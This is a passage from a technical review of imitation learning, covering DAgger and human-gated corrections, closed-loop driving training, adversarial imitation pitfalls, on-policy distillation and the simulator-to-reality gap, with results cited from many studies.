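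If the simulator cannot start from a chosen state, the learner can still train on the expert's recorded transitions alongside its own. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ren, Swamy and colleagues proved that mixing the two can greatly reduce the interaction needed, and found it much more efficient than standard methods on continuous control tasks. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action to estimate how valuable a state is, since the learner's own next action may be poor early in training. In *The Virtues of Pessimism*, a learner with expert data took between 700,000 and 1.5 million steps to reach 90% of the expert's performance on four simulated robot tasks. A fast simulator can run that many steps quickly, but a physical robot would need a great deal of practice to complete them.

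In *IL-SOAR*, Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025) improve exploration by training several estimates of how good each action is and favouring actions that might turn out to be good. This sends the learner to parts of the task it knows little about. Across four simulated robot tasks, it roughly halved the number of runs existing methods needed to reach the same performance.

Resetting the learner to expert states can waste effort if it could never reach those states on its own. A humanoid robot might learn to put a basketball through the hoop from beside the rim, yet be unable to jump that high. It would do better to practise a shot from the ground. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which the learner can reach the expert's state but cannot do what the expert does next. For example, a robot arm can bring a peg to a hole but lacks the sense of touch that a person would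 use to insert it.

The GUITAR algorithm can start from states that the learner is able to reach, such as those in imperfect demonstrations by the same kind of robot. In one test, a barrier blocked the expert's route through a maze. Of the methods that used practice runs, only GUITAR found another route. In another test, the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's, so it could not physically be reset to the expert's exact posture, but starting from suitable postures sped up learning. Both tests used states from the best policy the learner could follow, which engineers would not normally have in advance. Every method needs an exponential search in some tasks of this kind, even if it can query an expert.

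Restarting just before a failure can also work best. *ESCAPE* (2026) trained a collision-avoidance policy with help from an expert and compared restart points after a collision. On hard tasks, going back 15 steps led to a success rate of 72.9%, versus 67.9% for restarting from the beginning. On easy tasks, restarting from the beginning worked better.

### Closed-loop training for driving

Driving is the main practical application of these ideas. Developers have large logs of human driving and realistic simulators, and practice in traffic is dangerous. In *closed-loop* training, the policy learns from its own rollouts.

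The log stops being a reliable guide once the simulated car leaves the human driver's path. *Lao Siji* (2026), which trains the open-source driving system openpilot on its own runs in reconstructed scenes, explains that the log then describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic. If the simulated car is two seconds behind, for example, the human's recorded braking may come too late for the car in front. In such states, the method therefore uses the log only for the car's sideways position in its lane.

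Other methods keep the simulated car close to the recorded path. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes two of them, CAT-K and RoaD. CAT-K fine-tunes traffic models on closed-loop runs. RoaD guides a policy's runs with expert data and then uses those runs as new demonstrations. *Apollo World* (2026) feeds a traffic model's predicted states back into it and compares the resulting path with the recorded one over several steps. This part of its training needs no reward.

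*OPTED* (2026) compares closed-loop training with additional cloning under the same training budget. Its method raised the driving scores of two policies, LTFv6 from 26.5 to 41.8 and VaVAM from 3.9 to 37.1. A version of RoaD also did better than cloning, but not as well as OPTED. Part of OPTED's advantage comes from a teacher that supplies better targets during the learner's own runs, so the method is closer to learning from an expert who can be asked. Only the RoaD result is evidence about training with a simulator but no such teacher. In separate results, the average distance between infractions rose from 140 to 210 metres for LTFv6 and from 70 to 220 metres for VaVAM, which is still far too short for road use.

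More cloning can make collisions more frequent. In *Lao Siji*, a version of openpilot trained on recordings for longer matched the recorded paths better than related versions but added the most at-fault failures. The change in its overall score was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's final policy, trained in closed loop, still had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs. Nine of the 10 in left turns were with crossing or oncoming traffic, and 7 of the 12 in right turns were with stationary vehicles.

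Many driving systems also add a hand-written reward, so they fall outside the simulator regime as defined here. *AXE* (2026) first imitates human logs and then uses reinforcement learning. Its reward combines progress along the route with sideways alignment, minus penalties. A car that collides or leaves the road loses a full point, and the run ends. Apollo World separately penalises collisions by 10 points. *PerlAD* (2026) rewards lane-keeping and progress and penalises collisions. It found that imitation alone often left cars colliding or stuck at the start. These rewards supply information about safety that the demonstrations may lack, so the improvements do not show that matching the expert would have been enough.

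Anyone who writes a reward by hand must decide how to weigh one goal against another, the problem that led Abbeel and Ng to use demonstrations. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) uses separate weights for leaving the road, colliding and making progress, which determine how the car trades safety against speed. If penalties dominate early in training, the car may learn not to move. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes agents that freeze on the road instead of heading for their goal.

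Some developers no longer rely on human trajectories. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a cloned policy, DrivoR, with a version trained through *self-play*, in which simulated drivers learn by driving among one another. The cloned policy's average speed in collisions was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play version, which means about seven times the energy for the same car. In one scene, the cloned policy hit the back of a car that was slowing down, probably because the recordings contained few examples of the moments before an emergency stop. The cloned policy did better in the hardest group of scenes, but only because it drove less safely. The self-play version was more cautious, gave way to other road users and often got stuck, so a score based on route completion alone would have favoured the cloned policy.

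### Signs that training is failing

In adversarial training, the reward can rise because the discriminator has become worse rather than because the policy has improved. Engineers therefore need a separate measure of the policy's performance, such as the share of laps completed.

A discriminator that is too accurate is also a problem, because its rewards give the learner little indication of which actions are better. If D is 0.01 for one of the learner's actions and 0.001 for another, the rewards are about 0.01 and 0.001. The discriminator can become too accurate for reasons unrelated to driving, such as a difference in image quality when the expert's images come from a real camera and the learner's from a simulator. Two warning signs are that the discriminator stays almost perfect for many rounds and that the quality of rollouts swings sharply between rounds. For their 2023 experiments, Swamy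 and colleagues made GAIL more stable by changing how it measures the difference between learner and expert, penalising abrupt changes in the discriminator's output, and using a different optimiser for both networks.

**Rewards for surviving.** The formula −log(1 − D) never gives a negative reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that a learner may therefore go round in circles to collect more reward instead of finishing. Suppose a lap takes 600 decisions, a run can last 1,000, and the car drives well enough to keep D at 0.5. Finishing the lap earns about 416 points. If the car instead circles just before the line for the remaining 400 decisions, it earns another 115 even if D falls to 0.25. The alternative formula, log D, is never positive, which creates an incentive to end the run early. The same lap scores −416, while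 a car that crashes after ten decisions with a D of 0.1 scores −23.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces the problem to the reward after a run ends, which these methods implicitly set to zero. Its method treats "finished" as a state in which the car remains, and learns a reward for that state too. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that the learner then also has to match the time the expert spends in this state. In the example, the driver spends 400 decisions there, a car that circles spends none, and a car that crashes after ten spends 990, so the discriminator can detect both faults. Runs that are much longer or shorter than the expert's are a simple sign of this bias.

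**Success only from the expert's states.** A policy trained with resets may complete the lap from most points on the driver's line but fail from the starting grid. An average over all practice runs can hide this failure, so engineers should test from the ordinary start and report that result separately. They can also plot success against each run's starting point on the expert's trajectory. If success falls steadily as the starting point moves back toward the grid, the learner can finish the task but has not learned to reach its later stages. It may then help to use fewer expert resets, or to reset to states the learner can reach by its own actions.

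## Training with an expert who answers queries

An expert who answers queries can tell the learner the right action, so the learner doesn't have to search for it as it does with only a simulator. Training becomes supervised learning again, but on states the learner itself has reached. The main burden is then on the expert's time, and the result depends on how good the answers are.

### How DAgger works

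The standard method is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It has five steps:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for an action in each of those states.
4. Add the states and answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, then return to step 2.

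At the end, engineers test the policies from all the rounds and keep the best one.

Early policies can be so bad that they mostly visit states a competent policy would never reach. DAgger therefore lets the expert share control. At each step, it executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round.

The method keeps data from earlier rounds because each round covers only the latest policy's mistakes. Suppose the car runs wide to the left of a bend in one round, and the driver always answers that it should steer right. A policy trained on those images alone might steer right everywhere and leave the track on the other side. The next round would then teach it to steer left, and training could go back and forth without settling. A policy trained on all the rounds has to handle both cases. Ross and colleagues saw this kind of instability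 in a video game when they used a version of an older method, SEARN, that completely replaced its policy each round. The same version worked well for reading handwriting, where only one of the inputs, the previous letter, depended on the learner's own output.

The guarantee for DAgger comes from a property called *no regret*. Over many rounds, the average error of a no-regret method approaches that of the best single policy anyone could have picked afterwards, with all the data in hand. In DAgger, each policy's error for a round is its error on the states it reached itself, before any training on them. If these errors average 3% over 20 rounds, at least one of the 20 policies makes errors in 3% or fewer of the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, one of the policies has an imitation gap of at most

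μTε + a constant,

where μ is the task's recoverability, T is the horizon and ε is the error of that best single policy on all the states collected.

If no available policy can copy the expert in all those states, ε stays large no matter how many rounds are run. Gao and colleagues likewise point out that the bound assumes the learner can achieve low error in the states it visits. The version of the theorem for limited data needs on the order of T² runs, or a million for a horizon T of 1,000. Ross and colleagues expected that a sharper analysis could reduce this to roughly T log T.

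The experiments needed far less data. Ross and colleagues used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and the learner was a linear model that steered five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel picture. Each round was one lap, which gave about 1,000 labels. As in Bagnell's kart-racing example, more demonstrations did not fix the cloned policy, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The linear model was therefore already capable of staying on the track, but it had lacked labels for the right states.

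In Super Mario Bros., the cloned character often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. The data from DAgger's later rounds included those positions. The stages were about 4,250 units long. Mario covered 2,980 on average when the expert controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round, possibly because the expert's occasional moves freed him and produced more varied data.

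Retraining on all the collected data becomes slow as the dataset grows. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* explains that any no-regret method, such as gradient descent on each new batch of data, can replace this retraining and provide similar guarantees.

### When two good answers make a bad one

Correct labels can still produce a dangerous policy. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone learning to fly through a forest from an expert who passes trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the expert turns 30° left half the time and 30° right the other half, the policy that minimises squared error takes the average, 0°, and flies straight into the tree, as at the traffic island. DAgger does not help, because further queries return the same mixture of left and right turns. In the simulation, the drone trained with DAgger tended to crash into the first tree.

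The earlier remedies for this problem, dividing actions into bins or using a diffusion policy, change how the policy represents its actions. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, DAeQuIL, instead changes what counts as an error. After each round, a second network searches for the measure on which the policy's and the expert's actions differ most in the states just visited. That measure becomes the loss for that round's data, and the policy then trains on the data from all rounds, each with its own loss.

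For the drone, the operator indicated whether a crash was imminent and the size of the change in heading, regardless of direction. When a tree is close, the expert always turns 30°, so a learner that flies straight incurs a large loss. A 30° turn to either side brings the loss to zero, so the learner can pick a side. In ten trials on a single layout, DAeQuIL got the drone much further into the forest than DAgger did.

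The method relies on the operator knowing what matters. In the drone task, the operator cared about getting through the forest, not where the drone came out. If a wall stood to the right of the tree, a loss that ignores direction would treat flying into the wall as correct. DAeQuIL also had no advantage on a simulated rocket landing that cloning could already nearly solve.

### People who label and people who take over

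A person can label states after a run, as in Swamy's example of showing a driver recorded images, or during it, by turning a wheel that may not control the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that both ways produce poor labels. People steer by watching how the car responds and correcting, and they can't do that if it doesn't respond to them. When control is shared through β, the car responds to the driver only some of the time. This feels like a delay in the steering, and drivers may overcorrect. Switching control can even make the car unstable when both the person and the policy would be stable alone.

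In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the learner drives the car while a person watches. When the person considers the situation unsafe, they take full control, steer back to safety and then return control to the learner. The dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations, and only the person's driving during takeovers is added to it.

This makes each label more reliable but leaves many states without one. If the person takes over for 30 steps of a 1,000-step run, HG-DAgger adds 30 labels where DAgger would add 1,000. The moments just before the takeover, when the car began to drift, are among those left unlabeled. The learner may therefore get better at recovering from a drift but not at avoiding it. The data also depend on what the person considers unsafe and how quickly they react. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where people cannot spot danger and respond in time.

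DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to HG-DAgger either. It concerns the learner's error in all the states the learner visits, and HG-DAgger doesn't measure that error while the person is only watching. Kelly and colleagues offer no equivalent bound.

They tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. Each policy started from 10,000 demonstration labels, followed by five rounds of up to 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds as the learner took over more of the driving. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers' labels had deteriorated. They also tested a real car among simulated obstacles:

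| Method | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would drive a kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

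Takeovers also show where the policy is unreliable. Kelly and colleagues used several networks as the policy and recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. They averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, runs that started from states where disagreement was above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs from states below it, and about 20 times as many departures from the road. A robot can use a similar signal to call for help, which a later section covers. For such robots, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the takeover as a key influence on data quality.

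### Corrections for a robot that folds clothes

Developers now use human-gated correction when training large robot policies. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it for a two-armed robot that folds shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. They first trained a 6.6-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations of many two-armed tasks, then trained it on folding. When they ran it on the real robot, an operator took over whenever the robot got into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor position, such as a bad grip or misaligned cloth. After each round, they added the corrections to the dataset and trained the model again. They do not report how many rounds this took.

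The folding data came to 37 hours, with 21.9 for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3.0 for towels. The researchers collected corrections in that order. They attribute the falling totals to the policy improving and reusing what it had learned from earlier garments, though a towel is also simpler to fold than a shirt. Operators take over less often as a policy improves, so the researchers suggest using the rate of takeovers to decide when to stop collecting data.

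In the test, the robot had to take a crumpled item from a basket, spread it out and fold it within five minutes. Each garment had 20 trials:

| Garment | π0, an earlier robot model | DeMaVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 90% | 95% |
| Skirt | 95% | 100% |
| Trousers | 65% | 75% |
| Towel | 55% | 100% |
| Average | 76.3% | 92.5% |

DeMaVLA succeeded in 74 of 80 trials and π0 in 61, and 9 of the 13 extra successes were with towels. None of the tests shows how much the corrections contributed, because the two models also differ in design and earlier training. When Su and colleagues increased the earlier training from 500 hours to 5,000 and kept the shirt-folding data the same, success rose from 55% to 100%.

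Corrections also take an operator's time in every round. Gao and colleagues suggest learning from rewards when expert actions are hard to obtain but a program or person can check the outcome, such as whether a shirt is folded.

### Planners and solvers as experts

An expert program can label every state the learner reaches because, unlike a human driver, it doesn't get tired or need to feel the car respond, though its answers still take computing time. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) reviews how researchers train fast policies to copy slow optimisation programs, and measures what queries add.

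The test task is scheduling appointments at a clinic with four doctors and about 100 requests a day. A receptionist must assign each caller to a doctor or refuse the request. Urgent patients tend to call late, so the receptionist has to keep some appointments free for them. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 points if the patient is urgent and 50 otherwise. Assigning a patient to a doctor they did not ask for carries a tenth of that penalty.

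Gawas and colleagues compared three kinds of expert. The first knows every call that will come that day, the second plans for a single forecast, and the third plans for 5, 15 or 30 randomly generated versions of the rest of the day. The learner, a small network, trained on labels from 4,000 simulated days, either all at once or in 400 rounds of DAgger with 10 days each.

| Expert | Cost without DAgger | Cost with DAgger | Reduction | Training time without DAgger | Training time with DAgger |
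|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the future | 2,137 | 1,957 | 8.5% | 0.5 hours | 13.5 hours |
| One forecast | 1,962 | 1,943 | 0.9% | 1 hour | 18.3 hours |
| 5 possible futures | 1,758 | 1,748 | 0.5% | 3.8 hours | 17.0 hours |
| 15 possible futures | 1,695 | 1,694 | 0.1% | 12.1 hours | 25.8 hours |
| 30 possible futures | 1,679 | 1,674 | 0.2% | 23.7 hours | 45.2 hours |

DAgger made a substantial difference only with the expert that knows the future, and it took 27 times as long to train. Using a better expert helped more than querying one. Without DAgger, the policy that copied the expert with five possible futures reached a cost of 1,758 after 3.8 hours of training, which is lower than the cost reached after 13.5 hours of queries to the expert that knows the future.

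Queries may help more than this experiment shows. According to the settings Gawas and colleagues list, the expert made 80% of the decisions throughout, so the learner had fewer chances to reach states through its own choices. The task is also forgiving in one respect, since a poor assignment uses up some capacity but doesn't leave the receptionist in a situation the expert never sees.

Labels from a solver don't need to be perfect. Gawas and colleagues let the solver stop once it could show that its answer was within a set percentage of the best possible one. A limit of 2% gave about the same results as 1% in half the training time, while 10% made the policy clearly worse. When only a few hours were available, many labels from the expert with 5 futures were more useful than fewer labels from the expert with 30.

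Most of the benefit comes after training. The expert with 30 futures took about 31 hours to work through the 1,000 test days, even with ten days running in parallel, and its decisions resulted in a cost of 1,647. The best learned policy came within 2% of that cost and took only milliseconds per decision.

### Experts who know more than the learner

The expert that knows the future performs best when it runs the clinic itself, at a cost of 1,299, but the policies that copied it were the worst in the table. When a patient with a minor complaint calls at noon, the expert accepts if it knows that few urgent calls will follow and refuses otherwise. The learner cannot tell these two kinds of day apart at noon, so it sees contradictory labels for the same state. Without DAgger, the learner turned away 15.0% of urgent patients, compared with 1.2% for its expert.

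Labels like these are correct, but the learner cannot imitate them, and collecting more of them does not help. The same problem can arise in driving when the teacher is a program that knows the position of every road user in a simulator and the learner has only a camera. Suppose the teacher brakes hard when a cyclist is hidden behind a parked van, which happens at one van in ten. A learner trained with squared error brakes at a tenth of full strength at every van, and one trained with logarithmic loss brakes hard at one van in ten, chosen at random. A sensible driver with the learner's view would slow down at every van, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it knows where the cyclists are.

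Querying the expert helped somewhat in the clinic because the learner's decisions led to days that the expert would not have produced, and the expert then had to plan again from there. The share of urgent patients turned away fell to 11.5%. Gawas and colleagues found that the expert's labels also became more varied and came to resemble those of the expert with one forecast. The final cost was still about 50% above the expert's.

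The more effective remedy is an expert that decides with the same information as the learner, as the expert with 30 possible futures does. This expert performs worse than the one that knows the future, but the learner can copy it almost exactly. Gawas and colleagues note that most earlier work on such problems used experts that either know the future or ignore it.

Human experts can also have more information than the learner. Kelly and colleagues' drivers could see the whole scene, while their policy received only a few measurements, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. The Mario planner also had access to the game's hidden state, which may be one reason the learner fell well short of finishing the stages.

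### Language models as teachers

Running a language model requires no physical simulator, because each action only adds a *token*, a word or piece of a word, to the text. A model that uses tools still needs somewhere to run its commands, but the computer that trains the student is enough for ordinary answers. The teacher is another model, so it can score thousands of answers without the fatigue a human expert would feel.

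In *on-policy distillation*, the teacher grades every token of the student's own answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration and compares the method with the two main alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning, which is cloning, also gives feedback on every token, but in text the student did not write. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the student's own text, but much less of it, often a single score for a whole answer.

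The training objective is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or reverse KL, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At each position in the answer it is

Σ S(v) · log(S(v) / T(v)), summed over all possible next tokens v,

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v. Computing the full sum is expensive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the teacher would have to send 100 million probabilities for an answer of 1,000 tokens. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) describes a cheaper version, common in recent open models, that asks only for the teacher's probability of each token the student actually wrote. For the same answer, that is 1,000 numbers. Each token then gets the score

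log T − log S.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.59, and the token becomes more likely. The student then writes new answers and the process repeats. Unlike in DAgger, the student does not see what the teacher would have written instead, so it only learns about tokens it tries.

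Cloning with logarithmic loss minimises the forward KL, which swaps the roles of S and T. The choice matters when the student is too small to copy everything. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by either of two correct methods and is wrong 1% of the time. Two possible students compare with it as follows:

| | First method | Second method | Wrong answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
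| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Student A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favours student B, which covers both methods but is wrong a third of the time, while reverse KL favours student A, which has almost abandoned the second method but is right 99% of the time. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL penalises a student for giving probability to things the teacher would not do, but not for dropping some of the things it would do. Reverse KL also solves the drone's problem, since always turning left is acceptable and flying straight ahead is not. However, the student loses variety, which matters if the abandoned method is the only one that works on some other problem.

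The teacher's answers may still be unreliable. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher has to score whatever text the student writes, and argues that researchers should therefore check how reliable the scores are on that text. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, a teacher that rarely makes such mistakes may have little experience of how to continue. It may give high scores to later lines that follow logically from the mistake.

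On-policy distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared the two on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained on a teacher's recorded answers. Reinforcement learning brought it to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and used 17,920 GPU hours, or about two years on one graphics processor. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours. The comparison assumes that a stronger teacher has already been trained. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, querying the teacher through on-policy distillation added nothing to cloning when the student could represent its teacher.

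Access to the teacher can be an obstacle too. A model's owner may forbid others to train on its answers, or may withhold the token probabilities that the standard method needs. Zhang and colleagues mention newer versions of on-policy distillation that work without those probabilities.

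## The gap between simulator and reality

Unlike a language model, a car or robot that practises in a simulator later has to act in a world that the simulator only approximates. If a driving policy completes 95% of its simulated laps but only 70% of its real ones, the reality gap is 25 percentage points. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "performance gap" and uses "reality gap" for the differences between the environments that cause it. A policy can do equally well in both environments even when they differ. For instance, a car that can handle a wide range of grip may drive well on a real track even if the simulator's friction is wrong.

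The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Gao and colleagues report that legged robots trained entirely in simulation now routinely walk in the real world without further training. Robots that handle objects usually also need some real data, because contact, deformation and vision are harder to simulate.

### Where the gap comes from

Gao and colleagues trace the gap to errors in sensing, dynamics, training situations and success criteria. Aljalbout and colleagues also discuss simulated people, who tend to follow simple, predefined patterns.

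| Part of the gap | Example | Typical symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A real depth sensor misses shiny surfaces | The right movement in the wrong place, or failures in certain light | Compare simulated and real sensor readings for the same state |
| Dynamics | Wrong friction, or motors that respond instantly | Overshooting, slipping or jamming | Send the same commands to the simulator and the robot |
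| Starting situations and objects | Every simulated cup stands upright | Failures concentrated on certain objects or layouts | Break the results down by condition |
| Other people's behaviour | Simulated drivers always give way | A policy that relies on others to avoid it | Compare how simulated and real people respond to the same manoeuvre |
| Success criteria | A peg counts as inserted once it is deep enough, even if it would fall out | Simulated successes that would be failures in reality | Inspect a sample of simulated successes |

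Dynamics includes delays as well as forces. At 20 metres per second, a car travels two metres further before a steering command takes effect if the delay grows by a tenth of a second. Aljalbout and colleagues note that motor controllers often contain filters and safety limits that the manufacturer does not disclose. Simulators also rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors with less torque. Contact is another common source of error. To keep calculations fast and stable, the popular simulator MuJoCo lets objects overlap slightly, so a part may slide into a tight hole where a real one would jam.

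For the dynamics test, engineers can use recordings they already have. They feed the commands from a real run into the simulator and calculate the *offline replay error*:

(1/T) · Σ ‖simulated state − real state‖², summed over the T steps.

A high error suggests the simulator is inaccurate for the situations in that run. But the replayed commands do not respond to what happens in the simulator, so a small early difference can grow even if a policy that reacts to its surroundings would have corrected it.

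Another test is to rebuild a real failure in the simulator. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) automates this for robots that plan by predicting the result of each skill, such as pushing a box. After a failure, the robot repeats the skill in a simulated copy of the scene. If the simulated result matches the real one, the robot's prediction was wrong, and more simulated examples can correct it. If the results differ, the likely cause is the gap between the simulator and the world. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an office robot grips a drawer correctly but cannot pull it open, although the simulated drawer opens easily. Force measurements then show that the real drawer has a soft-close damper, which the simulated one lacks.

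### Why a small simulator error matters

Suppose that, for any state and action, the simulator and the world produce different next states with probability at most δ. Imagine two runs of the same policy, one simulated and one real, that start in the same state. As long as the runs are in the same state, they stay together at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. By step t they have had t − 1 chances to separate, so the probability that they have done so is at most

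1 − (1 − δ)^(t−1) ≤ (t − 1)δ.

If each step earns between 0 and 1, the two runs can differ by at most 1 per step once they have separated. The difference between the simulated and real total rewards is therefore at most

Σ (t − 1)δ = δT(T − 1)/2, for t = 1 to T.

With a δ of 0.0001, the bound is about 50 steps' worth of reward for a horizon of 1,000 steps and about 5,000 for a horizon of 10,000.

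This is a version of the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual formula overstates the error on long tasks because it can count more than 100% of runs as separated. Adding up 1 − (1 − δ)^(t−1) directly gives 48 steps instead of 50 at a horizon of 1,000, and about 3,680 instead of 5,000 at a horizon of 10,000.

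They also proved that their bound cannot be improved, using a pair of tasks much like the earlier cliff example. In one task, the policy stays in a good state forever. In the other, at each step it falls with probability δ into a bad state it cannot leave. If the simulator behaves like the safe task and the world like the dangerous one, the policy stays in the good state in every simulated run.

A simulator can therefore bring back the quadratic growth it was meant to remove. If the demonstrations come from the real world and the learner practises in the simulator, its real imitation gap is

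(expert's real reward − learner's simulated reward) + (learner's simulated reward − learner's real reward) ≤ εT + δT(T − 1)/2,

where ε is the difference per step that remains after training. With an ε of 0.001, the learner's simulated runs fall at most 1 step short of the expert's, but its real runs may fall another 50 short. More practice in the same simulator reduces only the first term. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because such bounds are already tight, improvements have to come from better ways of training simulators.

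The loss is much smaller if the policy can recover. If it can recover from any single difference between the simulator and the world after losing at most 10 steps, the second term falls to 10δT, or 1 step in this example. Recoverability, μ, does not measure this ability, because it describes the expert rather than the learner.

The bound is less useful when the simulator is always slightly wrong. If simulated friction is 2% too high, nearly every simulated position differs a little from the real one, so δ is close to 1. The effect of these small errors then depends on whether they fade or grow as the policy runs, as with the continuous actions discussed earlier.

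### A discriminator that recognises the simulator

In adversarial imitation, as mentioned earlier, the discriminator's rewards become uninformative if it recognises simulated images instead of judging behaviour.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can get worse as the learner improves. Early in training, the learner behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator can easily use behaviour to tell them apart. As the two become more alike, the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant details. The researchers therefore ended training runs early once the learner began to succeed, which gave the discriminator fewer examples of good behaviour labelled as the learner's.

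They tested this with a simulated robot arm that learned to lift a red block from 100 human demonstrations. With early stopping, GAIL scored about 165 out of 200. When they added two irrelevant blocks, its score dropped to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the demonstrations, so it could identify the expert's runs from those positions alone, however the arm moved. GAIL did much better when its training runs started with the blocks in the same positions, which supports this explanation. GAIL also did worse when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. All these runs were simulated, but a change of colour is a mild version of the difference between rendered and real images.

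TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each run, when neither the expert nor the learner has done much yet. Any consistent difference between the expert's and learner's frames at that stage is probably irrelevant to the task, so TRAIL trains the discriminator not to tell them apart. It scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. Without random changes to the images, such as their brightness and cropping, it scored only about 10. Early frames don't show every irrelevant difference. For example, real images may blur only when the arm moves quickly.

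Engineers can check for memorisation by testing the discriminator on demonstrations it was not trained on. In the test with extra blocks, GAIL's discriminator gave its training demonstrations scores close to 1 but classified new ones as the learner's runs. This check would miss a discriminator that recognises the real camera, because the new demonstrations come from that camera too. To detect that problem, it is better to run the same random policy in the simulator and on the robot. If the discriminator can tell the runs apart, it is using something other than skill.

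*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) points out that pooled demonstrations can also mislead a discriminator. If the demonstrations come from several laboratories, for instance, the discriminator may learn to recognise features of the laboratories instead of what the experts have in common.

### Policies that exploit faults in the simulator

A learner searches for any behaviour that earns a high reward, even if it works only because the simulator is wrong. Gao and colleagues list objects that pass through one another, sudden forces caused by numerical errors, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Imitation only partly prevents this. If the discriminator receives only states, a learner can match the expert's final state by pushing a peg through the side of a hole. Real demonstrations can even encourage such behaviour when the expert's method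 fails under the simulator's physics.

An easy check is to repeat successful runs with smaller time steps, stricter numerical settings or slightly different friction, and discard any that no longer succeed. Gao and colleagues recommend doing this before generating a large dataset, because otherwise the same fault may appear in thousands of training examples. The check will not catch a mistake present under all these settings, such as a missing drawer damper.

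### Correcting the simulator and preparing for its errors

*System identification* adjusts the simulator's settings, such as mass and friction, until it reproduces measurements from the real robot. The measurements have to cover the physical effects that matter for the task. Rapid changes of direction show how quickly the motors respond, and controlled pushes reveal friction, but slow movements through empty space show little of either. Different combinations of motor strength and load can also produce nearly the same movement, so the measurements may not show which combination is right. Even with good measurements, adjusting friction can't make up for a part that the simulator leaves out.

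A *residual model* is a network that learns the difference between the simulator and reality, and it can correct some errors that adjusting the simulator's ordinary settings cannot. In ASAP, a method described by Gao and colleagues, a humanoid robot first runs a policy trained in simulation. A network then learns to adjust the actions inside the simulator so that the simulated movements match the robot's recorded movements, and the policy trains further in the corrected simulator. In tests that included a real humanoid, ASAP followed agile movements more accurately than system identification or domain randomisation did. But a residual model can learn the wrong correction, for example by compensating for a badly calibrated sensor. Engineers can check for this by testing at speeds and loads not in its training data.

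*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values. A car might practise with many levels of grip, delay and lighting. Very wide ranges can make a policy needlessly cautious, and they may still leave out the problem that causes real failures. OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube with a version that gradually widened the ranges. In ten reported trials, the hand solved cubes needing 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, twice. A policy can also learn to infer the current conditions from recent events, so it drives cautiously only when the road seems slippery.

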